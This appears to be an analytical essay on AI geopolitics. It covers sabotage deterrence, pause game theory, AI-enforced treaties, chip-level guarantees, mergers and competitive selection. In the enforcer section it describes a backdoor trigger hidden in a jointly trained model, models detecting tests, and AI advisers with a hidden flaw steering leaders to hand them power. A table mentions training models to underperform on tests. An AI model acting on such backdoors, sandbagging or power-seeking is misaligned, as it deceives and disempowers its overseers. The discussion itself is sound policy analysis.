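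A simple example shows how effective sabotage would have to be to deter a government. Suppose a project costs the government 20 and is worth 100 if it succeeds. If rivals can stop it 60% of the time, it is still worth 40 on average, so the government goes ahead. Sabotage has to work more than 80% of the time to deter it. If each successful sabotage also does 50 units of other damage, a success rate of about 53% is enough, but that much damage looks more like war.

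Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat of sabotage would be useful even against a state that raced anyway. That state would have to spend money protecting its data centers instead of on research, and its refusal to negotiate would show its rivals how serious it was. This is a good argument that sabotage could slow a race, but a weaker one that it could prevent superintelligence. If each attempt had a 95% chance of being stopped, the chance of stopping ten in a row would be about 60%.

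Rehman and colleagues worry that a state with poor intelligence about a rival's AI progress might attack too early. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They add that spies already target AI companies, most of these companies have lax security, and data centers are too large and hot to hide easily.

But a company could hand its research over to AI without building anything new, so rivals would need sources inside it to find out. MAIM therefore works best if companies remain fairly easy to penetrate, yet the strategy also has companies guard their models closely against terrorists. Superpowers have better hackers than terrorists do, so some level of security might keep out terrorists but not superpowers. Security would be hard to keep at that level as AI improved both attack and defense.

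Wildeford and Oscar Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that AI development has no event as unmistakable as a nuclear attack for rivals to respond to. Hendrycks and Khoja propose a red line at "intelligence recursion", meaning AI research that is fully autonomous rather than assisted by AI. Abecassis objects that the step from there to superintelligence might take days or weeks, too little time for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most forecasts allow months or years, and that states could agree on an earlier line if necessary.

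They also argue that a line doesn't have to be exact. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without specifying how destructive, and nobody has shut down the American power grid, though it is hard to know how much that warning contributed. Everyone would also notice a blackout, whereas companies will probably automate research gradually. AI already seems to be speeding up research at Anthropic, although people still direct the work. A government that waited until no human researchers were needed might find that most of the shift had already happened.

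**Could sabotage start a war?** Rehman and colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja say those words describe the bid for dominance, and that sabotage would be self-defense. The victim would probably disagree, especially if it thought its AI was for medicine and economic growth. Norms might change as governments come to understand the danger, as Hendrycks and Khoja expect, but the first attack could come before then.

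In Powell's terms, sabotage also has a drawback when the attacker loses little by it, because a smaller shift of power is then enough to justify an attack. A cyberattack that delays a rival by six months might seem worthwhile long before a war would, so each side might face a series of attacks and have to decide whether to answer them. Protecting data centers better could make open war more likely. Hendrycks and Khoja think that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer war if it lost hope of either disrupting the leaders or stealing their models.

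### Would states really go to war over AI?

Rendall and colleagues see reasons to doubt that a state would launch a preventive attack to stop a rival from building superintelligence. Superintelligence doesn't exist yet, and politicians may dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop a rival's program. Bombing its data centers could start a war between the United States and China, which both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either taking that risk over an activity that looks harmless. For this last point they cite Wildeford and Delaney, and Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash's RAND working paper on preventive attack.

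States that feared a rival's decisive advantage have started preventive wars before, and the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962. Rendall and colleagues think a government might do so again rather than let a rival gain the power to dominate it, especially if it could see the rival's AI rapidly improving itself. A crisis over Taiwan would be particularly dangerous because China already claims the island, and competition for Taiwan's chips could make that dispute more likely to turn into war.

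The models above make the nuclear objection look stronger than the others. If war destroys a fraction *d* of everything at stake and both sides are very patient, Powell's condition for preventive war is that the other side's chance of winning must rise by more than *d*/(1 − *d*). This threshold is 0.25 when war destroys a fifth, but 1 when it destroys half, and no probability can rise by more than 1. A government that believed this would accept even total subordination on the best terms it could get. But a government might instead think that a limited strike would not lead to nuclear war, or that a rival with superintelligence would offer it no terms.

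The balance could survive a preventive attack. In Fearon's and Powell's models the winner takes everything, but a strike that destroyed only the leading power's data centers would leave several powers in place. It might even preserve the balance for a few years. The same powers would then have to decide whether to resume the race, with more reason to distrust each other.

### When self-interest favors a pause

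States might avoid the problem by not building superintelligence. The usual objection is that each state would rather race whatever the others did. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) shows that this preference depends on how much states fear losing control of superintelligence.

In the model, two states each choose to race or to pause. Winning safely is worth 1, and losing to a rival that stays in control of its AI is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. A catastrophe harms each state by *C*. If the winner raced, the risk *r* of catastrophe is 15%, a figure based loosely on surveys of AI researchers. If the winner paused, the risk is zero.

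Racing against a rival that pauses multiplies a state's odds of winning by *e*<sup>B</sup>. Here *B* is *r*/σ, and σ measures how uncertain the outcome is. Let *q* be the rival's chance of winning when both states make the same choice. A state then prefers to pause alongside a pausing rival if

*C* ≥ (*W*/*r*)(1 − *e*<sup>−B</sup>)*q* − 1,

and prefers to pause even while its rival races if

*C* ≥ ((1 − *r*)*W*/*r*)(*e*<sup>B</sup> − 1)*q* − 1.

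For two equal states, these formulas give the following thresholds:

| Conditions | Pauses if the rival pauses | Pauses even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Loser gets nothing, σ = 0.1 | *C* above 1.6 | *C* above 8.9 |
| Loser gets 30% of the winner's benefit, σ = 0.1 | *C* above 0.8 | *C* above 5.9 |
| Loser gets nothing, σ = 0.2 | *C* above 0.8 | *C* above 2.2 |

In the first row, both states race if they consider a catastrophe less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. Between 1.6 and 8.9, each wants to do whatever the other does, so the result depends on whether they trust each other to pause. Above 8.9, both pause. This last threshold is high because pausing alone achieves little. If only one state pauses, the racing state wins 82% of the time, so the risk of catastrophe falls only from 15% to about 12%.

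The result changes if one state is clearly ahead. Suppose it would win 88% of the time if both states made the same choice, with the other conditions as in the first row. When *C* is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the follower races, because the follower has little to lose and the leader's caution gives it a chance to win. Above 3.6, both pause, and neither has to trust the other as much as two equal states would. A large lead could therefore make a pause easier to reach, but a rival might start a preventive war to avoid falling that far behind.

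Roussel and colleagues argue that *C* is rising, or at least that people increasingly see it as high. They cite warnings from leading researchers, the 28 countries that signed a declaration on AI risks at Bletchley Park in 2023, and polls in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is shown to be safe. This evidence doesn't show how a government would weigh a catastrophe against defeat. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's view that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which suggests a high *W*. They also find little sign that China is racing to superintelligence, though it might start if it came to believe the United States was.

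The model leaves out several things that would make a pause harder. It includes only two states, which each choose once and judge the danger in the same way. Roussel and colleagues expect that additional states would shrink the range of conditions that favor a pause. The model also assumes that each state knows whether its rival has really paused.

A pause in the model is also milder than a ban. When both states pause, one of them still wins and gets the full benefit, but more safely. A moratorium that kept superintelligence from everyone would give up that benefit for as long as it lasted, so a government that badly wanted it would need a higher *C* to accept the moratorium.

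In the model, a frightened state also has no way to stop its rival. A government that put *C* above 8.9 would pause and accept a 12% chance of catastrophe while the other side raced. In practice, it would have a strong reason to try sabotage first.

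## Permanent settlements: enforced treaties and mergers

States that could trust each other to keep a pause could also agree on much larger things, such as who will own what forever. *Freeing Thucydides*, an essay from July 2026, argues that AI could make such agreements enforceable. The title refers to the Thucydides trap, the danger of war when a rising power threatens to displace a dominant one. The essay credits Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organization Redwood Research, with the idea that AI could end these traps.

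### Why rivals might give up their armies

The argument begins with the cost of competition. States pay for armies whether or not they fight. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated military spending at about 2.5% of world output in 2024, and a war between great powers would cost far more. Rivals would therefore do better if they gave up the means to fight and shared the savings.

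They haven't done so because a state that disarms has to rely on promises its neighbors can break. Inside a country, people trust contracts because the state punishes whoever breaks them. No global body has ever had both the force to punish great powers and enough of their trust to be given that force. *Freeing Thucydides* proposes using AI to enforce agreements between states. An AI system in control of weapons might come with strong guarantees that it would follow fixed rules indefinitely, which no human institution can offer. Each power could then exchange its forces for a guaranteed share of whatever the parties were dividing.

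The essay predicts that the first agreements will be small and then grow. It argues that anyone who finds a division acceptable would rather secure it forever than leave it open to challenge. A single enforcer would end up controlling the use of force, although people might keep competing in other ways.

In the earlier example of preventive war, both sides would rather accept any permanent division that gave B between 0.6 and 0.8 of the total than fight. But A would break the deal once it was stronger. If an AI could hold A to the deal, B would have no reason to attack.

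In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom considered whether powers with advanced AI might unite by treaty and rely on AI to enforce it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that rivals could design AI systems whose goals are a compromise between the rivals' different values, then arm those systems to defend the compromise.

*Freeing Thucydides* mentions as precedents the American states, which handed control of their forces to a federal government, and the members of the European Union. Neither is very encouraging. Eleven American states tried to leave in 1860 and 1861, and the war to keep them in killed more than 600,000 people. The EU has no army, and Britain left it peacefully in 2020.

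Small agreements also seem unlikely to grow into a permanent one. The United States and the Soviet Union signed their first treaties limiting strategic weapons in 1972, and more than fifty years later the last of the series expired with no successor. An AI enforcer might have kept the treaties in force. But states that could see where the process was heading would contest its first step. If a modest limit on computing power would weaken the leading state in every later negotiation, that state would judge the limit by the final settlement it expected to follow.

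### Building an enforcer both sides could trust

Each side would have to trust the enforcer to carry out the treaty and do nothing else. *Freeing Thucydides* suggests that the parties could train it together, inspect each other's AI systems, and hold the weights in joint custody. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and whoever controls them can copy or alter the model.

Joint training lets both sides examine the data and test the result, but a saboteur might still hide something. Suppose an engineer working for A secretly multiplies two large primes and trains the model to obey A whenever it is shown those primes. The model can recognize them with a single multiplication, but B's inspectors can't trigger the behavior without first factoring a number with hundreds of digits. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman use factorization as an example of an input that an AI system can recognize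 but its testers can't produce.

They would therefore also look inside the model. Testers could search for signs that it was trying to work out whether it was being tested, or alter its beliefs so that it was sure it wasn't. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think it more likely than not that an institution willing to pay for this could eventually build AI that people can understand in such detail. *Freeing Thucydides* accepts that inspecting weights doesn't by itself show how a model will behave, and that the inspectors' tools need checking too.

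An enforcer that began honest might also change as it learned. Its designers could restart it often from a well-tested state and put important decisions to a vote among copies with different experiences. If each of five copies has an independent 5% chance of having drifted from its original aims, the chance that a majority have drifted is about 0.1%. However, all the copies would share any flaw that came from their training, so adding more copies to the vote wouldn't reveal it.

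Training an enforcer that was honest to begin with could also be difficult. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman wrote in 2023 that people knew less about predicting and controlling advanced AI than about predicting and controlling one another. They suspected that enough time and effort would solve the problem. An enforcer would matter most in unprecedented situations, such as a signatory's attempt to seize it or a weapon that nobody had thought of when the parties wrote the treaty.

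Joint custody creates a different problem. If two powers each hold half of the key needed to run the enforcer, either can switch it off, and a power about to break the treaty would do so first. If three powers hold parts of the key and any two parts are enough, two powers could use the enforcer against the third. The parties could avoid both problems by letting the enforcer run without their consent, but then they couldn't stop it if it went wrong.

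*Freeing Thucydides* replies that verification only has to be good enough to make the deal better than the alternative. In the preventive-war example, suppose the treaty gives B 0.7. Since war offers only 0.6, B would accept up to a 14% chance that the enforcer fails and leaves it with nothing. If B instead lives in a tolerable balance, where it holds half of everything and loses 5% of that half to arms and the occasional risk of war, it should accept a failure rate of no more than 5%. States would therefore be most willing to trust a poorly tested enforcer when they most feared war, and a mistake made then could be permanent.

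The essay doesn't regard human trust as a great obstacle, because leaders will already rely on AI to run their armies and economies. Those systems would negotiate the treaty, explain its merits to the leaders, and perhaps enforce it afterwards. But if the AI systems on both sides shared a hidden flaw, they might recommend a treaty that transferred power to themselves, and the leaders would have no independent adviser likely to notice.

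### Guarantees built into chips

Parties that don't trust an AI enforcer might still trust a much simpler device. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose sealing each AI chip in an enclosure with a second, smaller processor. All data entering or leaving the chip would pass through this "guarantee processor", which could sign statements about what the chip had done. They call the whole device a flexHEG.

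The processors on thousands of chips could combine their records into one signed statement, for example that a company trained a model with less than a certain amount of computation. Outsiders could check the signature without learning the exact amount or anything else about the model. If somebody tried to open the enclosure, the device would erase its secret signing key and might also destroy the chip.

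FlexHEGs could enforce rules as well as report on compliance. A chip might block its own use in a very large training run unless several governments had signed their approval. It might also stop working unless its owner installed an update every three months or so, and these updates would allow the parties to change the rules.

A state would hesitate to run its economy on chips with a rival's processor inside. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that rivals could design the processor together and make one another justify every choice. Rivals that can't work together could each supply a processor for every device. The device would lock if the two processors gave different outputs, so neither side could falsify a report alone. But either side could secretly build its processor to give a different output on command,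 which would turn off the other side's chips.

Factories would need watching too. Aarne and Petrie suggest that inspectors thoroughly examine one in every thousand finished devices, chosen at random. If inspectors always recognize a compromised device, the chance of catching a cheat depends on how many compromised devices the cheat makes.

| Compromised devices | Chance that inspectors examine at least one |
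|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% |

Sampling would therefore work well against a state that wanted to train a forbidden model on a huge number of chips, but it would do little to stop a state from stealing a model, since a single compromised device might be enough.

States could also evade the system by stockpiling ordinary chips, running a secret factory, or claiming that some of their flexHEGs had gone missing. Aarne and Petrie propose a registry of factories, chips and data centers, and expect intelligence agencies to look for cheating as they do with nuclear weapons. Missing flexHEGs would be less worrying if they needed a license to operate and stopped working when it expired.

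Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of the device is feasible, though early versions may be less secure and able to enforce only simple rules. FlexHEGs require less trust than an armed AI because they wouldn't have to exercise much judgment, but that also means they could do less. A chip can count its own calculations, but it could not easily detect whether it was steering a drone, let alone whether the drone was carrying packages or bombs.

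### Keeping rivals equal or keeping them safe

Aarne and Petrie distinguish two promises a state might make about its AI. A balance-of-power guarantee is a promise that AI won't greatly change the relative strength of the major states. A sovereignty guarantee is a promise that the state won't threaten the independence of the others, however strong it becomes.

A state could give a balance-of-power guarantee in several ways, each with its own weakness:

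| Measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Limit the computation used to train each model | Better methods get more from the same computation |
| Limit total data center capacity | One side may still use its capacity more efficiently |
| Limit what models can do, as measured by tests | Developers may train models to do badly on the tests |
| Share access to the leading models | The leader may delay unless a trusted third party holds the models |
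| Let each side disable much of the other's AI hardware | A crisis could shut down AI everywhere |
| Put all frontier AI into one joint project | Governments must give up their own projects |
| Limit the size of armed forces | AI may bring military advantages that need no new forces |

Limits on hardware and training are the easiest of these to check. Sharing looks more attractive to followers because it gives them something to use. The leader's model could run on a follower's flexHEGs so that the follower couldn't copy or alter it, and the leader couldn't see how it was used or take it back.

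The leader gives up much less under sovereignty guarantees, because it can keep growing. It might promise not to develop anything that would undermine other states' nuclear deterrents. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a similar treaty in 1972, limiting missile defenses, but the United States withdrew from it in 2002. Missile defenses are recognizable, but a state would have to open all its research to monitoring to show that it wasn't working on some unforeseen way to disarm its rivals. Such monitoring might be possible if AI systems on flexHEGs did most of the research, though it would be very intrusive.

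The leader might instead promise not to deploy powerful non-nuclear weapons for attack. Aarne and Petrie speculate that drones could contain AI verifiably trained to help defend territory and to refuse to help conquer it. They admit the distinction isn't clear. For example, a strike on missiles an enemy is about to launch might count as either attack or defense.

A follower that accepted a sovereignty guarantee would be taking a great risk, because it might be too poor and backward to object by the time somebody invented an unforeseen weapon. Under a balance-of-power guarantee, it would still have the strength to respond if the leader cheated. Followers should therefore ask for a balance-of-power guarantee early, while they have something to bargain with. Leaders would much prefer to promise sovereignty, and a compromise could be hard to reach.

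### Would states keep such an agreement?

Aarne and Petrie compare agreements based on verification with agreements based on rules inside the chips. Under verification, each state proves that it is following certain norms, and the others retaliate if it stops. Under a ruleset, the chips themselves block forbidden computations, and changing the rules requires signatures from all or most of the participating states.

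Aarne and Petrie think that verification would probably be more stable than a ruleset, unless a cheat could do something decisive within hours. A state could not suddenly abandon a ruleset, because it would first have to make new chips, which would give the others time to respond. But if one state found a way around the rules, it could be the only one not bound by them, and it might stop the others from changing the rules in response by withholding its signature. Under verification, the others could drop their own restraints as soon as they detected the cheating.

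They also use a simple model to ask when a state would rather keep an agreement than break it and race. In an even simpler version, the agreement prevents catastrophe and is worth 1 to each side, winning the race is worth *V*, and losing or suffering a catastrophe is worth nothing. If the state that breaks the agreement wins with probability *p*, provided there is no catastrophe, and *r* is the risk of catastrophe, it keeps the agreement when

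(1 − *r*)*pV* < 1.

| Value of winning (*V*) | Cheat's chance of winning (*p*) | Risk of catastrophe needed to deter it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 75% | 11% |
| 1.5 | 90% | 26% |
| 2 | 75% | 33% |
| 3 | 75% | 56% |

The first row is close to Aarne and Petrie's conclusion that a perceived risk of about 10% could be enough. The other rows show how much this result depends on governments having modest ambitions. A government that valued dominance at three times the existing balance would cheat even if it thought the race had a 50% chance of destroying it. The agreement also has to keep working every year, because a cheat needs only one good opportunity.

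### Merging goals

Under an enforced treaty, the parties keep their own goals and some mechanism stops them from cheating. In a merger, they create a single agent that pursues a combination of their goals. Once that agent controls their resources, no separate party is left with a reason to cheat.

The usual way to combine goals is to add them up with weights. Suppose A cares about exploring space, B cares about restoring forests, and together they can afford one of three projects.

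| Project | Value to A | Value to B | Sum with equal weights | Sum with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telescopes | 10 | 0 | 5 | 8 |
| Forests | 0 | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| A smaller program of each | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

With equal weights, the merged agent chooses the mixed program, which is better for each side than a coin toss between telescopes and forests. If A's weight is above 0.7, the agent builds only telescopes and B gets nothing. A weight is therefore not a share of the outcome, and a party that negotiated a weight of 0.2 might be shocked to receive nothing. The method also rewards lying. If B claimed that forests were worth 15 to it, equal weights would give it the forests.

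Fixed weights have a further drawback if the parties disagree about facts. Suppose a survey will soon show whether a planet's richest ore is in the north or the south. A is 80% sure it is in the north, and B is 80% sure it is in the south. After the survey, the merged agent will divide 100 units between them. Each party values extra units less the more it has, at a rate that leads the agent to divide them in proportion to the weights. Fixed equal weights therefore give each party 50 units whatever the survey finds. But the parties could instead bet on the survey, with 80 units going to whoever is right and 20 to the other. Each would then expect 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 20 = 68 units on average, and both would prefer the bet to a certain 50.

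Andrew Critch proved a general version of this in *Toward Negotiable Reinforcement Learning* (2017). When the parties' beliefs differ, an agreement that neither could improve on without the other losing, as each judges it beforehand, has to shift the weights over time. A party's weight after a series of observations is proportional to

its starting weight × the probability it had given to those observations.

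The effect builds up quickly. Suppose A had given each of 20 events a 60% chance and B had given each a 50% chance, and all 20 happen. A's weight is then 1.2<sup>20</sup>, or about 38, times B's, and B would get only about 2.5 units in 100. Two powers that merged as equals would effectively have become one, without either breaking the agreement. Fixed weights would have protected B, but a confident B would have rejected them. Parties that wanted to go on existing in some form could set a minimum for each weight, but by their own estimates this would be a worse deal.

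The writer Wei Dai argued in 2019 that AI systems may be able to merge much more easily than people or states can. Governments can't rewrite their own motives or inspect each other's, but two AI systems whose goals were written down in a usable form could build a successor with the combined goals, check it, and hand over their resources. This would be harder for systems like today's, whose goals nobody can write down.

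In *AGI Will Drastically Increase Economies of Scale* (2019), Dai gave a second reason to expect fewer and larger actors. Companies already gain from size. Suppose one monopoly makes a part at no cost and sells it to another, which turns it into a product at no further cost, and customers buy 100 − *p* units at a price of *p*. If each company maximizes its own profit, the product sells for 75, customers buy 25 units, and the companies make a combined profit of 1,875. A merged company would charge 50, sell 50 units and make a profit of 2,500, and its customers would be better off too.

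Companies can't grow indefinitely, largely because it is hard to get people with different interests to work together. Copies of one AI with the same goal would have little trouble cooperating. Dai concluded that a country might put its whole economy under the control of one AI and outcompete any country that refused. That may go too far, since a large organization also has to find out what is happening in all its parts, and a single mistake can spread everywhere. But easier coordination would still favor larger organizations.

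If powers could merge easily, any power left out of a merger would be in danger. In the earlier three-power example, a merger of A and B would remove the distrust between them that protected C, just as an unbreakable contract would. C would need to offer A or B better terms first, so all three might rush into mergers that they would have rejected with more time.

### World government

If every major power joined the same settlement, the result could be a world government. Alexander Wendt argued in *Why a World State Is Inevitable* (2003) that one will eventually form anyway. He reasoned that groups have more reason to unite as weapons become more destructive, and that people and states denied recognition as equals keep fighting for it. Wendt thought that only a state that recognized everyone and held a worldwide monopoly on legitimate organized force could be a stable end point, and guessed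 that it would take 100 to 200 years to form.

AI weakens this argument in one respect. Wendt assumed that excluded groups could cause enough trouble that others would eventually have to accept them. A government with obedient machines and thorough surveillance might be able to suppress them indefinitely.

William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar describe a much faster route in Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026). Whoever builds the first AGI has to decide whom it will obey, and the obvious choice is the project's board. If AGI quickly led to superintelligence, the board could gain a decisive strategic advantage and would then determine what happened to everyone else. MacAskill and Hadshar think a private company is the least likely to gain that advantage, because its government could take it over. Other countries might hold back a government's project by threatening war or withholding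 chip-making equipment. A project run by allied governments whose countries contained the whole chip supply chain would be harder to restrain.

Since they take this possibility seriously, MacAskill and Hadshar favor a project run by several democratic governments over one run by a company or a single country. If one member became authoritarian, the others could oppose it. They don't favor including every country, partly because the United States would be unlikely to accept the loss of power. They also cite a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern. In the countries most likely to join such a project, the figure was 31%. They hold these views weakly, and other considerations might outweigh them.

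They would also fix each country's voting power in advance, with more for larger countries. If votes followed population, a country could gain power by creating digital citizens. A country with 1% of the world's people could outnumber everyone else in seven years if its population doubled every year. Fixed votes prevent this, but after a century of unequal growth, a country's share of the votes might be far from its share of the population.

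The case against world government is that it puts everyone under the same rulers, with no other countries left. When there are several governments, people can flee a bad one, and its neighbors can resist it. Its citizens can also see that other countries do better and demand changes. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite Bryan Caplan's view that Soviet officials lost faith in their system partly because people elsewhere were visibly richer and happier.

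A coalition of democracies answers part of this objection, but it leaves out China and Russia, which have nuclear weapons and good reason to fear the project. MacAskill and Hadshar acknowledge that such countries might steal the models, cut corners on safety in their own projects, or attack. Their plan would offer outsiders major benefits and credible assurances of their sovereignty, but little formal power. Unless those assurances could be enforced against the strongest coalition in history, its rivals would have to accept the kind of promise that a rising power can't normally make credible.

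### Obstacles to a bargain

The parties have to negotiate any settlement while AI is changing their strength. *Freeing Thucydides* acknowledges that faster change makes commitment problems worse, but argues that higher stakes also give everyone more reason to negotiate. A commenter on the essay objects that the stakes might become intolerable and lead to war. Much depends on whether the parties can build and check an enforcer before the shift in power is complete.

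The rising side may also prefer to wait. In the preventive-war example, A accepts a permanent share of 0.3 because B would otherwise attack. If A believes B's leaders would never risk nuclear war, it can drag out the talks until it is strong enough to demand more. Nuclear deterrence would then help keep the peace but weaken the declining side's bargaining position.

Bargainers also need to agree on how strong each side is, which *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* expects to be difficult without spies in the rival's leading project. FlexHEGs might help by letting a state prove how well its model did on a test without revealing the model. Tests should be more reliable here than in arms control, where a state that wants to appear harmless can train its model to fail. A state bargaining for a larger share has to show strength, and its model can't pass a fair test that is beyond its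 abilities.

Conflicting goals need not prevent a settlement, because a lottery with the same odds as a war would be better for both sides than fighting. But this can fail if the parties value each other's losses. Suppose two equal powers can split 100 units or fight for the 80 that a war would leave, and each subtracts *s* units for every unit its rival gets. Peace is then better for each by 10 × (1 − *s*). When *s* is 0.5, the gain from peace is halved, and when *s* is 1, it disappears. *Freeing Thucydides* calls such preferences fairly contrived. States do often want their rivals to be weaker, but usually because a strong rival is dangerous, and a reliable enforcer would remove that reason. Hatred between peoples and rivalry over status might remain even then.

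A settlement that the bargainers like may be terrible for everyone else. *Freeing Thucydides* warns that if AI systems obey political leaders personally, the leaders of the major powers could divide the world among themselves, take everyone else's property and make the arrangement permanent. If machines replaced the soldiers and taxpayers that rulers need, rulers would no longer have to offer those people anything.

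People outside the strongest powers have even less protection. Russia, Prussia and Austria avoided fighting one another over Poland by dividing it between 1772 and 1795, and Poland did not regain its independence until 1918. An enforced agreement of that kind would have no end date. Aarne and Petrie suggest letting smaller states act as a bloc whose signature is needed for any change to the rules, and guaranteeing everyone a minimum amount of unrestricted computation. Each additional signature makes abuse harder but slows the response to new dangers. Future people, animals and digital minds would have no signature, and MacAskill and Hadshar note that most beings who matter morally fall into these groups.

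### Securing the next ten years

The parties wouldn't have to settle everything at once. They could aim for MacAskill's lock-in escape velocity, using each secure period to prepare a longer one. A society that does this fast enough always has the next period ready before the current one ends. The risk per period has to keep shrinking as the periods get longer. If it halved each time, from 5% to 2.5% to 1.25% and so on, the chance of lasting forever would be about 90%.

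Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman give reasons to think this could happen. The first generation doesn't have to supply the resources for permanent stability or know how to achieve it. It can build an institution that should last a few decades, then use its experience to improve it. People would already have the central enforcement and careful vetting of AI they needed to survive the first years, so extending the institution's life might take few extra resources. The parties could begin without agreeing on their final goals, and lock in more of them as they became surer.

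MacAskill and Hadshar likewise want the first AGI project to start with interim rules that its members would renegotiate after a set number of years. Their precedent is Intelsat, which 11 countries set up in 1964 to run communications satellites. The American member began with 61% of the votes. The permanent agreement, which took effect in 1973, limited every member to 40% of the votes.

Satellites were much less important than superintelligence would be, and a dominant member might not be so generous again. The rule for what happens if renegotiation fails is therefore crucial. If the interim treaty expires, the weaker parties will have to bargain with whatever strength they have by then, and the treaty will only have delayed the problem. If the old shares continue until everyone agrees to change them, the weaker parties keep their protection, but any party that likes the interim terms can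 block a permanent agreement, and the provisional arrangement may become permanent by accident.

### Would several powers remain?

Whether a settlement preserves the balance depends on whether each party could leave it and still defend itself.

| Settlement | Could a party leave and defend itself? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Verified limits, with each side keeping its forces | Yes | Several powers |
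| Rules built into chips | Yes, if it kept other weapons or could make new chips in time | Several powers, less free to act |
| A joint project with a monopoly on frontier AI | Only until the project's lead became decisive | Probably a singleton |
| An armed enforcer stronger than all parties combined | No | A singleton, perhaps with narrow duties |
| A merger of some powers | Outsiders might be unable to resist | Fewer powers, perhaps one |
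| A merger of all powers | No separate party remains | A singleton |

*Freeing Thucydides* expects an enforcer with a monopoly on force, which would be a singleton. But an enforcer wouldn't have to be that strong. Suppose two powers with 60 units of force each give 10 to a jointly built AI that always defends whichever is attacked. An attacker would have 50 units against 70. With only 20 units, the AI couldn't conquer either power if it went wrong, and if it failed, each power could still defend itself against the other.

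A weak enforcer has drawbacks too. The powers would still pay for most of their arms, so they would save less than *Freeing Thucydides* suggests. If one of them grew to 80 units while the other stayed at 50, the AI's 20 would no longer be enough, so the treaty would have to limit growth or require the AI to grow too. A settlement that kept several powers in place would need continual adjustment. One that created a singleton could be much simpler, but it would depend on getting the enforcer right the first time.

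## How long competition changes the powers themselves

Two powers can both keep a treaty and still become unequal. Suppose A and B start equal, and their factories, machines and research all earn 10% a year. If A reinvests 30% of its income and B reinvests 25%, A grows by 3.0% a year and B by 2.5%. At first B consumes more, because it consumes 75% of its income and A consumes 70%. After about 14 years, A is rich enough to consume more than B while also investing more.

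| Years | Size of A compared with B |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.6 times |
| 200 | 2.6 times |
| 500 | 11 times |
| 1,000 | 130 times |

Small differences in growth can therefore end a balance without a war. If AI made both economies grow ten times as fast, at 30% and 25% a year, A would be 11 times the size of B after about 62 years. But 500 years of 3% growth would multiply A's output about 2.6 million times, so physical limits might stop the two economies from diverging that far.

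### How selection works

When competitors differ in some lasting way that affects their growth, the traits of the faster-growing ones become more common. Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, models this with the replicator equation from evolutionary game theory:

change in a group's share = its share × (its growth rate − the average growth rate)

Crawford applies the equation to groups of people with different values, but it also applies to powers. Power A starts with half of the total and grows 0.25 percentage points faster than the average of 2.75%, so its share at first rises by about 0.125 percentage points a year.

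B could avoid this by reinvesting 30% as well. The balance would survive, but B would have given up the higher consumption it preferred. Long competition can thus shrink some members of a balance or make them all more alike.

Long competition can also reward recklessness. If ten cautious powers grow by 2% a year, and ten reckless ones grow by 4% but each have a 1% chance of collapsing in any year, about six of the reckless powers will probably have collapsed after a century. But the survivors will have grown so much that the reckless group will, on average, be about two and a half times the size of the cautious group.

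Luck matters more when there are only two or three powers. A single reckless power would probably collapse within the century, leaving only its cautious rivals. Selection may be stronger inside each power, where thousands of companies and perhaps billions of AI systems could compete.

### Why competition might wear away values

Farming fed more people from the same land than hunting and gathering did, so farmers tended to win when the two fought over territory. Hunter-gatherers had to move, die or start farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and had more disease than hunter-gatherers, and most people would probably have rejected the change if they could have chosen for everyone. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi uses this history to explain an "evolutionary future", in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen.

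AI systems might change in a similar way. Owners who want results will make more copies of the systems that work hardest and fewer of those that spend time on anything else. After many rounds of copying, the systems' goals could change considerably, even if nobody meant them to. Assadi cites an extreme possibility from Bostrom, in which digital minds lose the capacity for conscious experience because it doesn't help them compete.

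Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), probably the best-known statement of this worry, argues that under intense competition, those who sacrifice their other values for an advantage will displace those who don't. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks the essay doesn't adequately distinguish two problems. In one, competition leaves everybody worse off, as an arms race does. All the competitors would then gain from an agreement to stop, and better technology may make such agreements easier.

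The other problem is that some values may put a power at a disadvantage even when nothing prevents an agreement. Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"*, gives the example of "locusts", agents that want only to expand and consume resources as fast as possible. Locusts will burn a resource for a small boost to growth, while a power that wanted the resource for something else would hesitate. An agreement to slow down would offer the locusts nothing they want.

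Countries today can still make some uncompetitive choices, which is some reason to doubt that competition is so powerful. Many restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, for example, even though nuclear power is generally safer and could make their economies more competitive. But Assadi suggests two reasons this freedom may not last. First, most societies can tolerate some inefficiency because they produce far more than they need to survive, and that surplus could disappear if growth reached physical limits while populations kept rising. Second, technology now changes so fast that conditions shift before the most competitive institutions can spread everywhere, but those institutions might have time to spread if technological change slowed.

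At technological maturity, new inventions would therefore no longer upset a balance, but slow selection would have enough time to do so.

### Competing now and spending later

A power can pursue growth without valuing it for its own sake. If B wants to fill the world with art, it can build factories as fast as A does and make the art later. Assadi credits Carl Shulman with an early version of this argument, which the AI researcher Paul Christiano then developed.

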